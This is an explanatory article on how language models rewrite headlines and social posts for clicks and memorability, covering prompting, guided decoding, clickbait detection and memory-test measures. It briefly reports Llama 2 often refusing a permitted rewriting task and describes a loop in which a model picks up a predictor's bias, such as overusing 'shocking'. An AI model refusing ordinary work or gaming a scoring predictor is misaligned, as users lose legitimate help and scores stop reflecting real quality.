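# Using language models to rewrite text for attention and memorability, and the concern about manipulation

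## What it means to rewrite text for attention or memory

Rewriting text for attention or memory means changing its wording so that more people notice it, click on it or remember it. Newspaper editors do this with headlines, and advertisers with slogans. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible new text, can now do it in seconds for almost no money. This worries people because wording that attracts attention can also mislead, and a model can produce such wording in bulk.

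The source text is the message someone gives the model to reword, and the rewrite is the model's version. The model takes in the source text with an instruction ("make this headline catchier") and produces the rewrite a word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. It generates every word anew, including those that match the original, rather than editing the source text in place. Training makes the model likely to preserve the facts, but nothing in this procedure guarantees that a name, a number or a "not" will carry over.

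Fidelity is how far a rewrite keeps the facts, emphasis and emotional tone of its source text. A rewrite can lose any one of these while keeping the other two. Fidelity matters more for rewriting than for writing from scratch, because a rewrite has a source text that it can distort and that readers can compare it with. If someone asks a model for any headline about school buses, there is no particular message to distort.

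Models also make changes that nobody asked for. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), researchers had models from three providers rewrite personal stories and tracked 13 features of style. The rewrites used fewer first-person pronouns and longer words, and read less like speech and more like a document. Instructions to preserve the writer's voice shrank these shifts by about a third but did not reverse them. Although the study used stories rather than headlines, people who want catchy text often want it to sound more conversational and say "you" more, so their requests probably have to counteract the model's default style.

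### A running example

Take a headline from a local paper as the source text, with three possible rewrites:

- Source text: "Council delays vote on school bus budget"
- (a) "Your school bus money: councillors put off decision"
- (b) "What the council just did to your child's school bus"
- (c) "School bus chaos as council abandons families"

Rewrite (a) keeps the councillors, the delay, the buses and the money, which is nearly all of the news. It adds direct address, the use of pronouns such as "you" or "we" to refer to the reader or the writer. It is slightly less faithful to the original, because "your" is a little loose when the budget belongs to the council, and "decision" is vaguer than "vote".

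Rewrite (b) also uses direct address, but it doesn't say what the council did, so the reader has to click to find out. This is a curiosity gap, the pull a writer creates by hinting at information and holding it back. Although no single word in (b) is false, the phrase "did to your child's school bus" suggests a cut or a cancellation, when the council had only postponed a vote.

Rewrite (c) has no "you" and very little gap. It drops the vote, the budget and the delay, and adds chaos and abandonment, which have no basis in the source text. The tone changes from neutral to angry. Someone who reads only (c) is likely to come away with a false belief.

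Both (b) and (c) are, in different ways, clickbait, meaning wording that wins clicks by withholding, exaggerating or misleading. People use the word loosely. Four automatic clickbait detectors that Molina compared agreed on a classification only 47% of the time, so any finding about "clickbait" depends heavily on which headlines the researchers called clickbait. *Click me…! The influence of clickbait on user engagement in social media* uses a distinction from earlier research that is easier to apply. Summary headlines state the main information, and curiosity headlines try to draw the reader in, for example with emotionally loaded words. The source text is a summary headline, and (a) mostly is too.

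Withholding more information in a headline does not reliably win more clicks. *When curiosity gaps backfire* analysed 8,977 headline experiments and found that more concrete wording could go with either higher or lower click rates. The paper infers that an intermediate level of concreteness works best. Readers can have no need to click if a headline gives away too much, or no idea what they would be clicking for if it gives away too little.

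Researchers often rely on two automatic scores when they have thousands of rewrites to check and cannot read them all. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and scaling its length by the length of the texts. The other score measures similarity of meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

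In the running example, word overlap ranks the most faithful rewrite, (a), last and the one that hides the news, (b), first. In its common form, ROUGE-L is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Rewrite (a) shares only "school bus" with the source text and scores 4/15, or 0.27. Rewrite (c) shares the same two words and scores 0.29. Rewrite (b) shares "council", "school" and "bus" and scores 0.35. A measure of similarity in meaning should treat (a) more fairly, since it can match "put off" with "delays". But it also reduces a whole text to one number, which can stay high when a rewrite makes a damaging change to a single word.

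### Noticing, clicking, remembering, liking and believing

People who say that a headline "works" may mean different things. *The History of Copytesting* reports that as early as 1923 the advertising researcher Daniel Starch listed five requirements for an effective advertisement: it had to attract attention, arouse interest, be believable, be memorable and produce a response. A text can do well on one of these and badly on another.

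Noticing is hard to measure directly, so researchers often measure it through memory. Murphy (1962), in *What Farmers Read and Like*, described more than twenty years of reader research at two Midwestern farm papers, where interviewers went through an issue page by page and asked people whether they had happened to see or read anything. Murphy distrusted the scores for headlines because people find it harder to remember noticing a headline than to remember reading part of an article. The problem persists in newer work such as *Reading dies in complexity*, an experiment with 524 people that used a memory test to gauge how much attention readers had paid to headlines.

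Clicks are much easier to count. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times a text was shown. An A/B test shows randomly chosen people different versions of a text and compares what they do. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) includes the results of one such test from Upworthy, a US news site whose archive of headline experiments many researchers have used. The headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 displays, a click-through rate of 0.56%. A version that presented Yoko Ono as the state's only defence against fracking got 34 clicks from 2,734 displays, or 1.24%. A third version got 19 clicks, and its four-click lead over the first could easily be due to chance. Click-through rates this low are normal, so A/B tests need thousands of readers.

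Engagement means measured audience reactions such as clicks, likes, shares or time spent. These do not always rise and fall together either. *Helping News Editors Write Better Headlines* (Szymanski, Orellana-Rodriguez and Keane, 2017) cites an analysis that found no correlation between how widely people share an article and how much of it the average visitor reads.

The two main forms of memory for a text are recognition, which is knowing on seeing it again that one has seen it before, and recall, which is bringing back its wording or content without seeing it. A text's memorability is how likely people are to do either. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) uses recognition scores for 2,500 English sentences. Participants reported whether each sentence was a repeat, and a sentence's score is the share of correct responses, so missing a repeat and "recognising" a new sentence both count as errors.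 "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98, and "I can't get hold of him" scored 0.72. Even the bland sentence did fairly well, because recognition is easier than recall. A high recognition score is no evidence that anyone could repeat the sentence the next day or explain it.

Whether readers liked a text is the easiest outcome to ask about, but it may be the least informative because respondents are polite. In the chapter *Just Getting Read Isn't Enough*, Murphy reported that 92.8% of the men who read one farm-management column said they enjoyed it, while 42.3% said its suggestions would be of practical help. Even fewer readers can end up believing a claim. An advertiser asked Murphy's team to check whether farmers accepted a claim about the efficiency of a feed. The ad had a good readership score, but of 47 men who had read at least some of it and gave an answer, 19 did not think the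 result was possible and only 7 thought it sounded reasonable.

Online advertising has the same problem. Nielsen's 2011 white paper *Beyond Clicks and Impressions* reports that an ad campaign's click-through rate had a weak positive relationship with how many people remembered the ad, and no relationship with awareness or opinion of the brand. The data are old, and Nielsen had a commercial reason to play down clicks because it sells measurements of brand opinion.

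Better evidence comes from an experiment in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026), in which 149 freelance writers summarised research articles in a headline and three sentences. Some could earn a bonus if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, and others if a reader chose to read more. Readers clicked on 20% of the summaries from the first group and 25% from the second. Among people who saw only a summary and could look at it while answering, the share of correct answers was 5.5 percentage points lower for the summaries written for clicks. When people had to answer from memory, the gap shrank to 2.8 points and was only marginally significant. The loss of knowledge came mostly from information the summaries left out, and much less from forgetting. Readers who clicked got the full details, which made up for much of the loss on average, but at least three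 quarters of readers did not click.

The click-seeking summaries contained no more factual errors than the others. Their writers cut details of the research and added material of their own, including more direct address, such as "you will learn how to sleep better". Readers of these summaries were somewhat more likely to take preliminary findings for official medical advice, though this result too was marginal. In the running example, this is closer to (b) than to (c), because the summaries gave a skewed impression while saying almost nothing false. Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, write summaries. When told to win clicks, it cut details as the freelancers had, but added almost nothing from outside the materials.

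Other experiments disagree about whether headlines affect what readers retain. Tucker's *The null effects of clickbait headlines on polarization trust and learning* reports two experiments in which clickbait headlines changed neither how much information people retained nor their trust in the media. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* cites a 2014 experiment by Ecker and colleagues in which a headline about a secondary detail left readers less likely to remember the article's key facts. The two results may be compatible, because Tucker's abstract describes clickbait mainly as emotional, partisan appeals, whereas Ecker's team changed what the headline emphasized. Misplaced emphasis may harm memory more than an excited tone does, but this is a guess from two studies with different designs. Knowing that such wording is faithful to the article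 is also not enough to tell whether it manipulates readers.

### Testing headlines before language models

Advertisers were comparing versions of a text on real audiences a century ago. Hopkins (1923) wrote in *Scientific Advertising* that advertising had, in some hands, "reached the status of a science", and the book's present publisher credits it with introducing testing to advertisers. The standard method became the split run, a print version of the A/B test. As the advertising executive Ogilvy describes it, half of a newspaper's copies carry one headline and half carry another. Both versions end by offering a free sample, and the headline that draws more requests wins.

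Coupons and samples were no use for testing articles, so Murphy's paper, *Wallaces Farmer*, sent different versions of an issue to different Iowa counties and interviewed about a hundred men and a hundred women for each version. The first test, in 1946, compared harder and easier prose. A 1960 test, which Murphy reports in *Using Research in Farm Publications*, used a rewrite much like those people now ask language models to produce. The original, a government press release on soil acidity, opened with a national trend in fertiliser use. The rewrite had shorter words and sentences and opened by asking farmers whether they planned to put a lot of nitrogen "on your fields this spring". Among men, 32% read at least some of the original and 47% at least some of the rewrite. The rewrite also turned a report about research into advice, a change of emphasis that readership scores don't measure.

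Stronger claims did not always attract more readers. In *Heads That Pull in Readers*, Murphy describes a fertiliser advertisement that ran under two headlines, one of which boasted of a 74-bushel increase from "tired" cornland. Under the plainer headline, 24% of men read some of the sales copy, compared with 15.9% under the boast. Murphy guessed that farmers did not believe the number, but with samples of this size, an eight-point gap could easily be luck. Murphy offered few firm rules about wording. One suggestion was to have the writer submit four or five headlines, let the desk add a few more, and "sort for the best".

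Newsrooms still work this way, though the sorting is faster. The *New York Times* has built its own A/B testing system, and the *Washington Post* ran 7,371 headline experiments between March 2021 and December 2022, according to ScienceBlog's *Simple headlines attract more online news readers*. For a long time, software only helped editors choose headlines. The tool that Szymanski and colleagues built with the *Irish Times* in 2017 suggested keywords and flagged headlines that people were likely to share, but editors still did the writing.

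Upworthy's staff had to think up every headline they tested, between four and five per article on average. A language model can write a hundred in a minute, or a different one for each type of reader. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, expect generative AI to speed up the tailoring of news to individuals for this reason. Testing has not become easier at the same rate. Upworthy showed each headline about 3,600 times, so testing a hundred variants would take some 360,000 displays, and Ye and colleagues point out that a news story goes stale within a day or two.

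## Prompting and steering a model to write catchier text

Most people who want a catchier headline from a language model use an off-the-shelf model and steer it with a prompt, the text they give it to work from. With the right software, they can also adjust the model's choices word by word, which researchers call guided decoding. Neither method changes the model, as training it on click data would. Anyone can write a prompt at little expense, but the results are hard to predict. Guided decoding comes closer to letting users set how strongly a quality appears in the text, though there is little evidence that the quality they are adjusting is catchiness.

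### Naming a tactic

The request "make this catchier" leaves the model to decide how. Given the headline about the school bus budget, it might address the reader, hide what the council did or invent some chaos. A more specific prompt names the tactic. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, wrote a prompt of this kind for articles from Upworthy. It names one of four strategies:

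- A summary headline states the core of the article.
- A curiosity headline withholds a key detail "without being misleading".
- An emotion headline puts the feeling up front.
- A direct headline addresses the reader or makes the story personally relevant.

The prompt also specifies whether to include names and details from the article, and it tells the model not to make anything up. If the article already has a headline, the model may use it as a guide to style but may not copy it.

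For the school bus story, "direct" would probably produce something like rewrite (a), "Your school bus money: councillors put off decision". "Curiosity" would produce something like (b), "What the council just did to your child's school bus". The condition about not misleading is hard to meet here, because whether a missing detail misleads depends on what readers imagine in its place.

Models do not always follow such instructions, so Schweisthal and colleagues added a check. In a second prompt, they give a model the article excerpt and the new headline, and ask which strategy the headline uses and whether the excerpt supports every claim. The program keeps the headline only if it uses the requested strategy and all its claims are supported. Otherwise it generates another, and drops the article after a fixed number of failed attempts. This can be slow. If one headline in ten passes, the program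 needs ten attempts on average. The check also covers facts better than emphasis, so rewrite (b) might well pass because no single word in it is false.

The paper's rewards are simulated, so it provides no evidence about which strategy attracts readers. The researchers wrote a table that ranks the four strategies for each combination of topic and tone. For public affairs, a summary ranks first and curiosity last in an informational tone, but curiosity ranks first in a surprising tone. A method that does well on this test has recovered the researchers' assumptions about readers.

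Asking for faithfulness in a headline prompt probably makes distortion less likely but does not rule it out. Similarly, in *Voice Under Revision*, instructions to preserve a writer's voice reduced the drift in style but did not stop it.

### Examples and audiences

A prompt can also contain examples. Each word the model produces depends on all the text before it, so including a few popular posts in the prompt makes similar wording more likely, even if nobody can say why those posts were popular.

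Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence*, tested prompts for making posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, more engaging. Their basic prompt told the model to revise a post to get more shares, likes and comments while keeping its core message. Other versions added two popular and two unpopular posts, posts that the author's audience had reposted, or a short summary of that audience's interests. The researchers used three small models, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Mistral, with between 2.7 and 7 billion parameters. They left out Llama 2 because it often refused the task.

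The researchers simulated how the rewrites would spread instead of publishing them. They trained a predictor on past reposts to estimate how likely a given user was to repost a given text from a given author. They then simulated the spread of each post from the author to followers, from those who reposted it to their followers, and so on, and averaged the number of users involved over 20 runs. The original posts scored 121.92. The table gives the average gain across the three models.

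| What the prompt added to the basic instruction | Gain in simulated spread |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.1% |
| Popular and unpopular posts, chosen at random | 16.1% |
| Popular and unpopular posts, similar to the source text | 14.3% |
| Any posts from the dataset, chosen at random | 17.5% |
| Posts that the author's audience had reposted | 16.3% |
| Posts that the most influential members of the audience had reposted | 14.1% |
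| Summary of the audience's interests | 14.8% |
| Summary weighted towards influential members | 12.5% |

Examples helped, but tailoring them to the audience did not. Random posts did slightly better than posts the audience had actually shared, even though the prompt described both as posts the audience had interacted with. One possible reason is that the researchers had kept only posts with at least five reposts in the network, so even the random ones had already spread a little. The differences between the better prompts may also be noise, since they amount to one or two percentage points.

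Examples helped the weakest model, Phi-2, the most. Its gain rose from 0.9% with the basic instruction to 13.0% with random popular and unpopular posts as examples, while Phi-3's rose from 15.2% to 19.1%. Current models are far larger than any of these, so examples may help them less.

All of these results are predictions of spread from a model trained on posts that people wrote, and there were no reposts of model-written text to check them against. The researchers also scored only spread, so a rewrite that abandoned the core message could still count as a success. With Phi-3, the accounts that already had the most followers gained the most. If the gains turn out to be real, such tools might widen the gap between popular and unpopular accounts, as Zhao and colleagues warn.

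### Personas

Another common technique is to give the model a persona, for example by starting the prompt with "You are a tabloid editor". This works in much the same way as giving examples. The model has learned from text by and about tabloid editors, and the description makes that style more likely. A persona is quick to write, but it changes several features of the writing at once. A tabloid editor's headlines are short and vivid, and some exaggerate, so someone who wants only short words would do better to ask for them directly.

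These techniques can be combined in many ways. A COLING 2025 conference paper on Dutch news tweets compared 18 combinations of model and prompt on three measures. With that many combinations, luck probably contributes to the winner's score, and the choice of measure can change which combination wins.

### Tailoring a headline to one reader

A news site that knows what each person has read can give each of them a different headline. Cai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Generating User-Engaging News Headlines*, illustrate this with an article about a restaurant owner who served Pope Francis during a visit to New York. A general headline was "The Pope Francis' New York Visit". For someone who often reads about Manhattan's Upper East Side, their system would produce "An Upper East Side Restaurant Owner Serves the Holy Father".

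The system starts by listing about ten key phrases from the article, such as "Pope Francis" and "Upper East Side". It picks the phrase closest to the headlines the person has read, and a model trained for the purpose writes a headline around it. Cai and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-3 to do the same. One prompt listed the titles of articles the person had read, and the other listed only the topics, which their system had picked out. On 100 articles, a news recommendation program scored the headlines 4.28 on average when GPT-3 was given the titles, 4.56 when it was given the topics, and 4.62 when the trained model wrote them. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. But it is useful to know that a short list of topics worked better than the raw history, since the history is easier to paste in.

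Tailoring headlines to a reader's interests can make them less accurate. When Cai and colleagues gave their headline writer several of a reader's interests at once, it sometimes joined unrelated things. One article about a pledge by billionaires to give to charity mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg and another Facebook founder had each turned 27. For a reader interested in both Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, the system wrote "The Giving Pledge: Zuckerberg and Gates at 27", although Gates was about twice that age. The researchers therefore limited the system to one interest per headline.

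Tailoring a headline to one interest can still distort the emphasis. For an article about a slump in the Chinese stock market, the system led with a 1.4% fall in the Shanghai index, which was true but a minor piece of evidence in the article. Sixteen volunteers rated the tailored headlines the best match for their interests, but they rated headlines from a model that did no tailoring the most appropriate for the articles. In *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*, Yang, Lian and Ao (2025) describe the same trade-off between personalisation and accuracy, and criticise earlier work for not checking facts well enough. Their remedy involves training a model.

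Someone who can only prompt a model can still put its steps in a sensible order. *Improved Personalized Headline Generation via Denoising Fake Interests from Implicit Feedback* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to identify the reader's interests, extract relevant facts from the article, match the two, look at example headlines for style, and then write the headline. This should help because the model has already listed the facts when it starts writing. However, it can still choose a minor fact because it suits the reader.

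The same paper uses a second prompt to judge the results. The model takes the persona of "an impartial judge", which doesn't guarantee impartiality, and gives a single score from 0 to 5. A headline must be both "factually perfect" and "maximally personalized" to score 5, but a 3 could mean either an accurate headline with little personalisation or a personal one that misses some of the facts.

Reading histories are an imperfect guide to interests. People sometimes click by accident or because a headline misled them. A system that treats every click as a sign of interest could tailor a reader's headlines to the clickbait they clicked on before.

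### Trying again with a score

A user can guide the model with predicted engagement scores instead of describing what readers like. The model rewrites the text, and a separate program predicts the new version's engagement. The user then puts that version and its score into a new prompt and asks for one that would score higher. After several rounds, the user keeps the version with the highest score. The scores affect each new attempt only through the prompt, and the model's weights don't change.

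The loop is only as good as the predictor, and it tends to make the predictor look better than it is. Suppose ten rewrites would all have a click-through rate of 1%, and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The highest of the ten predictions will average about 1.3%. The user would think the loop had raised clicks by almost a third, but it would only have found the rewrite that the predictor overrated most. More rounds make the overestimate worse. If the predictor has a consistent bias, such as scoring text with the word "shocking" too highly, the model can also pick that up from the scores and use the word more.

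Fidelity needs a separate check because, if each attempt starts from the previous one, small changes can add up until the headline no longer matches the story. A check like the one Schweisthal and colleagues used would catch some of these mismatches if it compared every version with the original article rather than with the previous version.

### Guided decoding

A prompt influences the whole rewrite at once, while guided decoding acts on each word, or part of a word, as the model produces it. At each step, the model gives every candidate a probability. A second, smaller model scores the candidates for a quality the user wants, and the program uses those scores to adjust the probabilities before it picks one.

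Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, set out the version that later work on headlines builds on. Their rule comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information:

P(word, given the text so far and the quality) ∝ P(quality, given the text so far plus the word) × P(word, given the text so far)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying, the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The language model already provides the last term. The smaller model supplies the other term, which estimates how likely the finished text is to have the desired quality if this word comes next. In one of their examples, a translation system is likely to continue a sentence with "want". If the user wants formal English, the smaller model rates "prefer" as more likely to lead to a formal sentence, and the multiplication shifts the odds from "want" towards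 "prefer".

The smaller model has to evaluate unfinished text, so Yang and Klein trained it on the openings of texts, each labelled according to how the whole text turned out. This lets it plan ahead a little. When steered towards the topic of space, their system wrote about a "mysterious ship" because the phrase led easily to a mention of Earth, even though "ship" was not on its list of space words.

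Yang and Klein had a small model complete 154 of Shakespeare's rhyming couplets, and used a program to check metre, rhyme and whether the line ended a sentence. The model never succeeded on its own, but it succeeded 21% of the time after fine-tuning and 44% with guided decoding. Its grammar score dropped from 0.52 to 0.44. Shakespeare's own lines passed the check only 45% of the time. A steered model gets better at whatever the checker measures, which may differ from what the user wants. Yang and Klein say that guided decoding cannot guarantee that every output has the desired quality.

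Guided decoding requires access to the model's probabilities for each candidate, so it does not work with a chatbot that returns only finished text.

### A dial for clickbait

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, applied this idea to headlines. They start from the view that clickbait uses the same devices as good headlines and merely takes them too far. Their paper pairs an acceptable use of each device with a clickbait use, summarised here:

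| Device | Acceptable use | Clickbait use |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap | Hold back some details but keep the main claim | Hold back essential facts to force a click |
| Emphasis | Match the strength of the words to the event | Overstate importance or certainty |
| Emotion | Bring out feelings that the story implies | Stir up fear or outrage out of proportion to the facts |
| Focus | Lead with the most newsworthy element | Lead with a dramatic side issue |
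| Lists and rankings | Use order or comparison to organise information | Use superlatives to make something seem exceptional |
| Vague references | Leave a reference open until the article explains it | Obscure who or what the story is about |
| Addressing the reader | Hint at why the story matters to the reader | Urge the reader to click |
| Unfinished stories | Signal that there is more, but give the outcome | Leave out the outcome |
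| Unexpected connections | Link ideas in a new way that the facts support | Force a misleading link |
| Questions | Frame real uncertainty | Build in a false premise or exaggerated stakes |

To turn this into a steering system, they took real Reuters headlines as neutral examples and had GPT-4o-mini write a clickbait version of each, using up to three of the devices. They then trained two scoring models on the results, one to estimate how likely a headline is to be clickbait and the other to estimate which devices it uses.

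Both scorers have to work on unfinished headlines, so the researchers trained them on every possible opening of each headline, giving each opening the label of the full headline. "The White House budget chief" opens both a neutral headline in their data and its clickbait version, so a scorer trained on it with both labels should learn that it isn't evidence for either. Only later words, such as "shocking", distinguish the two headlines. The training also gives short openings less weight.

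When the system writes, it scores each candidate word with this formula:

log p = log p(model) + λpos · Spos − λneg · Scb

Here p(model) is the probability from the language model. Spos and Scb are scores for the headline so far with the candidate word added, Spos for the devices the user wants and Scb for clickbait. Raising λpos favours words that use the chosen devices, and raising λneg penalises words that look like clickbait.

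As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model has three candidates for the next word, λpos is 0.5 and λneg is 0. Adding to the logarithm of a word's probability multiplies the probability itself, so the probability of "shocking" is multiplied by e^(0.5 × 0.9), or about 1.57, and that of "announces" by only 1.05. The program then rescales the three results to add up to 1.

| Word | Starting probability | Spos | Scb | λpos 0.5, λneg 0 | λpos 0.5, λneg 1 |
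|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| announces | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| reveals | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| shocking | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Steering raises the probability of "shocking" from 0.20 to 0.26 without the clickbait penalty, but lowers it to 0.14 with the penalty. The penalty also leaves "announces", the dullest word, more likely than it was before steering. At these settings, which Aperstein and colleagues used for their examples, a word gets a net boost only if its clickbait score is less than half its score for the chosen devices.

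The penalty is also weaker than the one in Yang and Klein's method. It adds the clickbait score itself, whereas their rule multiplies by the probability that the headline will not be clickbait. With only the penalty switched on, adding the score would leave "shocking" at about 0.10, while multiplying would cut it to about 0.01. Since the clickbait score cannot exceed 1, a λneg of 1 divides a word's weight by at most about 2.7. And once a headline starts with something like "You won't believe", every candidate word gets a high clickbait score, so the penalties cancel out in the rescaling and the steering has little effect.

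### Does the control keep headlines faithful?

Aperstein and colleagues conclude that their controlled rewrites are more restrained and "more semantically faithful to the source content". As evidence, they show five headlines, each rewritten once with the clickbait penalty and once without. They report no measurement of fidelity, and they leave human ratings and data on real engagement, such as clicks, to future work.

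The five examples do not support the claim very well. One source text reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. Without the penalty, the system wrote "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?" With it, the system wrote "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The second version drops the amount and suggests that taxpayers are losing out, which has no basis in the source text. The paper's own table classifies a question that exaggerates the stakes as clickbait.

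The headline about Apple changed in a similar way. In the source text, a legal case had exposed a rift in government over encryption policy. The uncontrolled rewrite mentioned a "deepening divide", while the controlled one added "Behind Closed Doors" and replaced the policy with "Encryption Secrets". In a football headline, the uncontrolled version kept Harry Kane's personal record and Dortmund's defeat. The controlled version dropped both and added a question about whether Kane's "Unstoppable Form" would bring "a New Era of Success".

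The other two pairs are more favorable to the method. A headline about Arctic drilling in a US tax bill became shorter and less florid with the penalty, though neither version mentions drilling. A headline about gambling in Venezuela was about equally overwrought with and without it. On a plain reading, the control made fidelity worse in three cases out of five. That is far too few cases to show that it does harm in general, especially since a model can write something different each time it runs, but they give no evidence that the control preserves the facts.

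This result is unsurprising because nothing in the formula compares the rewrite with the source text. Both scorers take only the new headline as input, so they can be trained to detect the style of clickbait but cannot check whether a claim is true. "Chaos at council meeting" would get the same scores whether it accurately described a fight between councillors or exaggerated a quiet decision to postpone a vote. Any fidelity in the rewrites must come from the language model being steered, which Aperstein and colleagues do not name.

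The training data is also a problem, because the researchers made examples of the clickbait uses in their table but none of the acceptable ones. The scorer meant to encourage good use of a device therefore learned to recognise the device from clickbait. When both controls are turned up, one part of the system pushes the headline towards clickbait and another pushes it away. The result may sometimes be a lively, honest headline, but no part of the system was trained to recognise one.

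The labels are doubtful too. GPT-4o-mini did not always use the requested device. When asked for a list or superlative, it produced "The dramatic truth behind migrant stowaways caught on a ferry", which contains neither. The clickbait scorer separated neutral headlines from clickbait almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But all the neutral headlines came from Reuters and all the clickbait from GPT-4o-mini, so the scorer may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. It would probably do much worse on headlines from real news sites, where Molina found that even purpose-built detectors often disagree.

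Researchers could fix some of these problems by writing examples of acceptable use and adding a third score that compares each rewrite with its article. The assumption that clickbait is a matter of degree is harder to fix. It suits emphasis and emotion, where a weaker word can solve the problem, but it fits less well where the table's distinction depends on whether a headline includes the outcome or whether a question has a false premise. Rewrite (b) of the school bus headline, for example, has no strong words to weaken. To make it faithful, the model would have to restore the fact that the council had only delayed a vote.

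## Memory experiments on reworded text

People are poor judges of what they and others will remember. *To Words and Beyond* cites two studies that compared people's ratings of memorability with the results of memory tests. For sentences, the correlation was weak (0.24). For pictures, it was negative, so people tended to rate the more forgettable ones as more memorable. An editor's feeling that a rewrite is memorable is therefore weak evidence, and researchers have to test memory directly.

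### Telling memory from guessing

The usual test is a repeat-detection task, in which people press a key whenever an item comes up again. *To Words and Beyond* used this task to produce its sentence scores. In *What makes a word memorable?*, Mahowald, Isola and colleagues showed each word for one second, with a pause of 1.4 seconds before the next. They used frequent repeats to check that people were paying attention, and measured memory with repeats that came 91 to 109 words, or about four minutes, after the first showing.

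Pressing the key for a repeat is a hit, and pressing it for something new is a false alarm. The hit rate alone can't measure memory, because someone who presses the key every time gets 100%. Researchers often combine the two rates into a sensitivity score called d' ("d-prime"):

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. In the theory behind the formula, every item feels familiar to some degree, items people have seen feel more familiar on average, and people press the key when the feeling passes a threshold. The score, d', is the distance between the average familiarity of old and new items. Someone who lowers the threshold gets more hits and more false alarms, but d' stays the same.

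Suppose that people who have seen the headline "Council delays vote on school bus budget" say they recognise it 80% of the time (hits), and that people who haven't seen it say so 20% of the time (false alarms). Its d' is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68. Now suppose the rewrite "Your school bus money: councillors put off decision" gets 85% hits and 27% false alarms. Its d' is 1.04 + 0.61, or about 1.65. People say they recognise the rewrite more often because it feels more familiar, even on first reading, but they are no better at telling whether they have seen it before.

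Other ways to correct for guessing can give different answers. Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives*, assumed that people always recognise an item they remember, and that they otherwise guess, saying they recognise it at the false alarm rate. The share of items remembered is then (hits − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms). The table applies each measure to the invented numbers.

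| Measure | Source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 85% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| Correct answers, if half the items are repeats | 80% | 79% |
| d' | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| Share remembered, by Georgiou and colleagues' formula | 75% | 79% |

The rewrite looks better in the last row and slightly worse in the two rows above it, although all three use the same data. Simpson, Wixted and Brady note in *Memorability as An Emergent Property* that hits and false alarms don't trade off evenly, so an accurate measure would need more than those two rates, for example reports of how confident people are in each answer. When a rewrite and its source text are this close, the choice of formula can decide which one scores higher.

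A five-point gain in hits is also fairly small. In *Lingering expectations*, participants read sentences and later judged whether they had seen particular words. They recognised 39.8% of the words they had seen once and 50.5% of those they had seen twice, so seeing a word a second time raised hits by about twice as much as the imaginary rewrite.

### What makes wording memorable

The best-known study of memorable wording, *You had me at hello* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues, 2012), used lists of memorable quotes from the film website IMDb instead of testing memory. The researchers took scripts from about 1,000 films and identified the lines that IMDb users had listed. They paired each one with an unlisted line of the same number of words, spoken by the same character nearby in the script. This gave them about 2,200 pairs in which the speaker and the scene could not explain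 why only one line was listed.

The listed lines had more unusual words. In 61% of pairs, the listed line was less likely than its partner according to a model of ordinary news prose, against 50% by chance. The listed lines' grammar was, if anything, more ordinary. They were also easier to reuse in other situations, with fewer words like "he" and "they", less past tense, and more of "a" and "an". The slogan "Quality never goes out of style", one of 431 the researchers collected, is similarly general.

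An IMDb listing shows that someone thought a line worth copying out, which is closer to quotability than to memory, and famous lines are often repeated. But the wording itself does help somewhat to distinguish the listed lines. Six people who hadn't seen the films picked the listed line 78% of the time, and about 11,300 people who later took the test online averaged 72%.

The finding about generality can be a problem for news, because a line that fits any conversation has to leave out names and circumstances, which are usually the facts in a headline. A model told to make the school bus headline quotable might write "Every child deserves a ride", which omits the council, the vote and the delay. When Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues compared sentences from news reports with their two sets of film lines, about two thirds of the news sentences were closer in vocabulary to the lines nobody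 had listed as memorable.

More recent studies test memory. One research group has scored 2,109 English words by how well people notice when each is repeated. The most memorable words tend to have a single meaning and few synonyms. The McGovern Institute's *MIT cognitive scientists reveal why some sentences stand out from others* gives "pineapple" and "avalanche" as examples, and lists "light", which has several meanings, and "happy", which has many synonyms, as harder to remember. It also describes a follow-up on sentences, in which "Every cloud has a blue lining!" was easier to remember than "You still had to prove yourself."

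In that follow-up, *Meaning distinctiveness as a key predictor of sentence memorability*, Clark, Tuckute and colleagues tested 500 people on 2,500 six-word sentences. They used embeddings to measure how much each sentence's meaning differed from the rest. People were better at remembering sentences with distinctive meanings and sentences made of memorable words. The two factors had almost the same weight in Clark and colleagues' conference abstract (0.31 for distinctive meaning and 0.33 for memorable words), although the McGovern Institute presents meaning as the most important factor. Distinctive meaning helped most when the words were forgettable.

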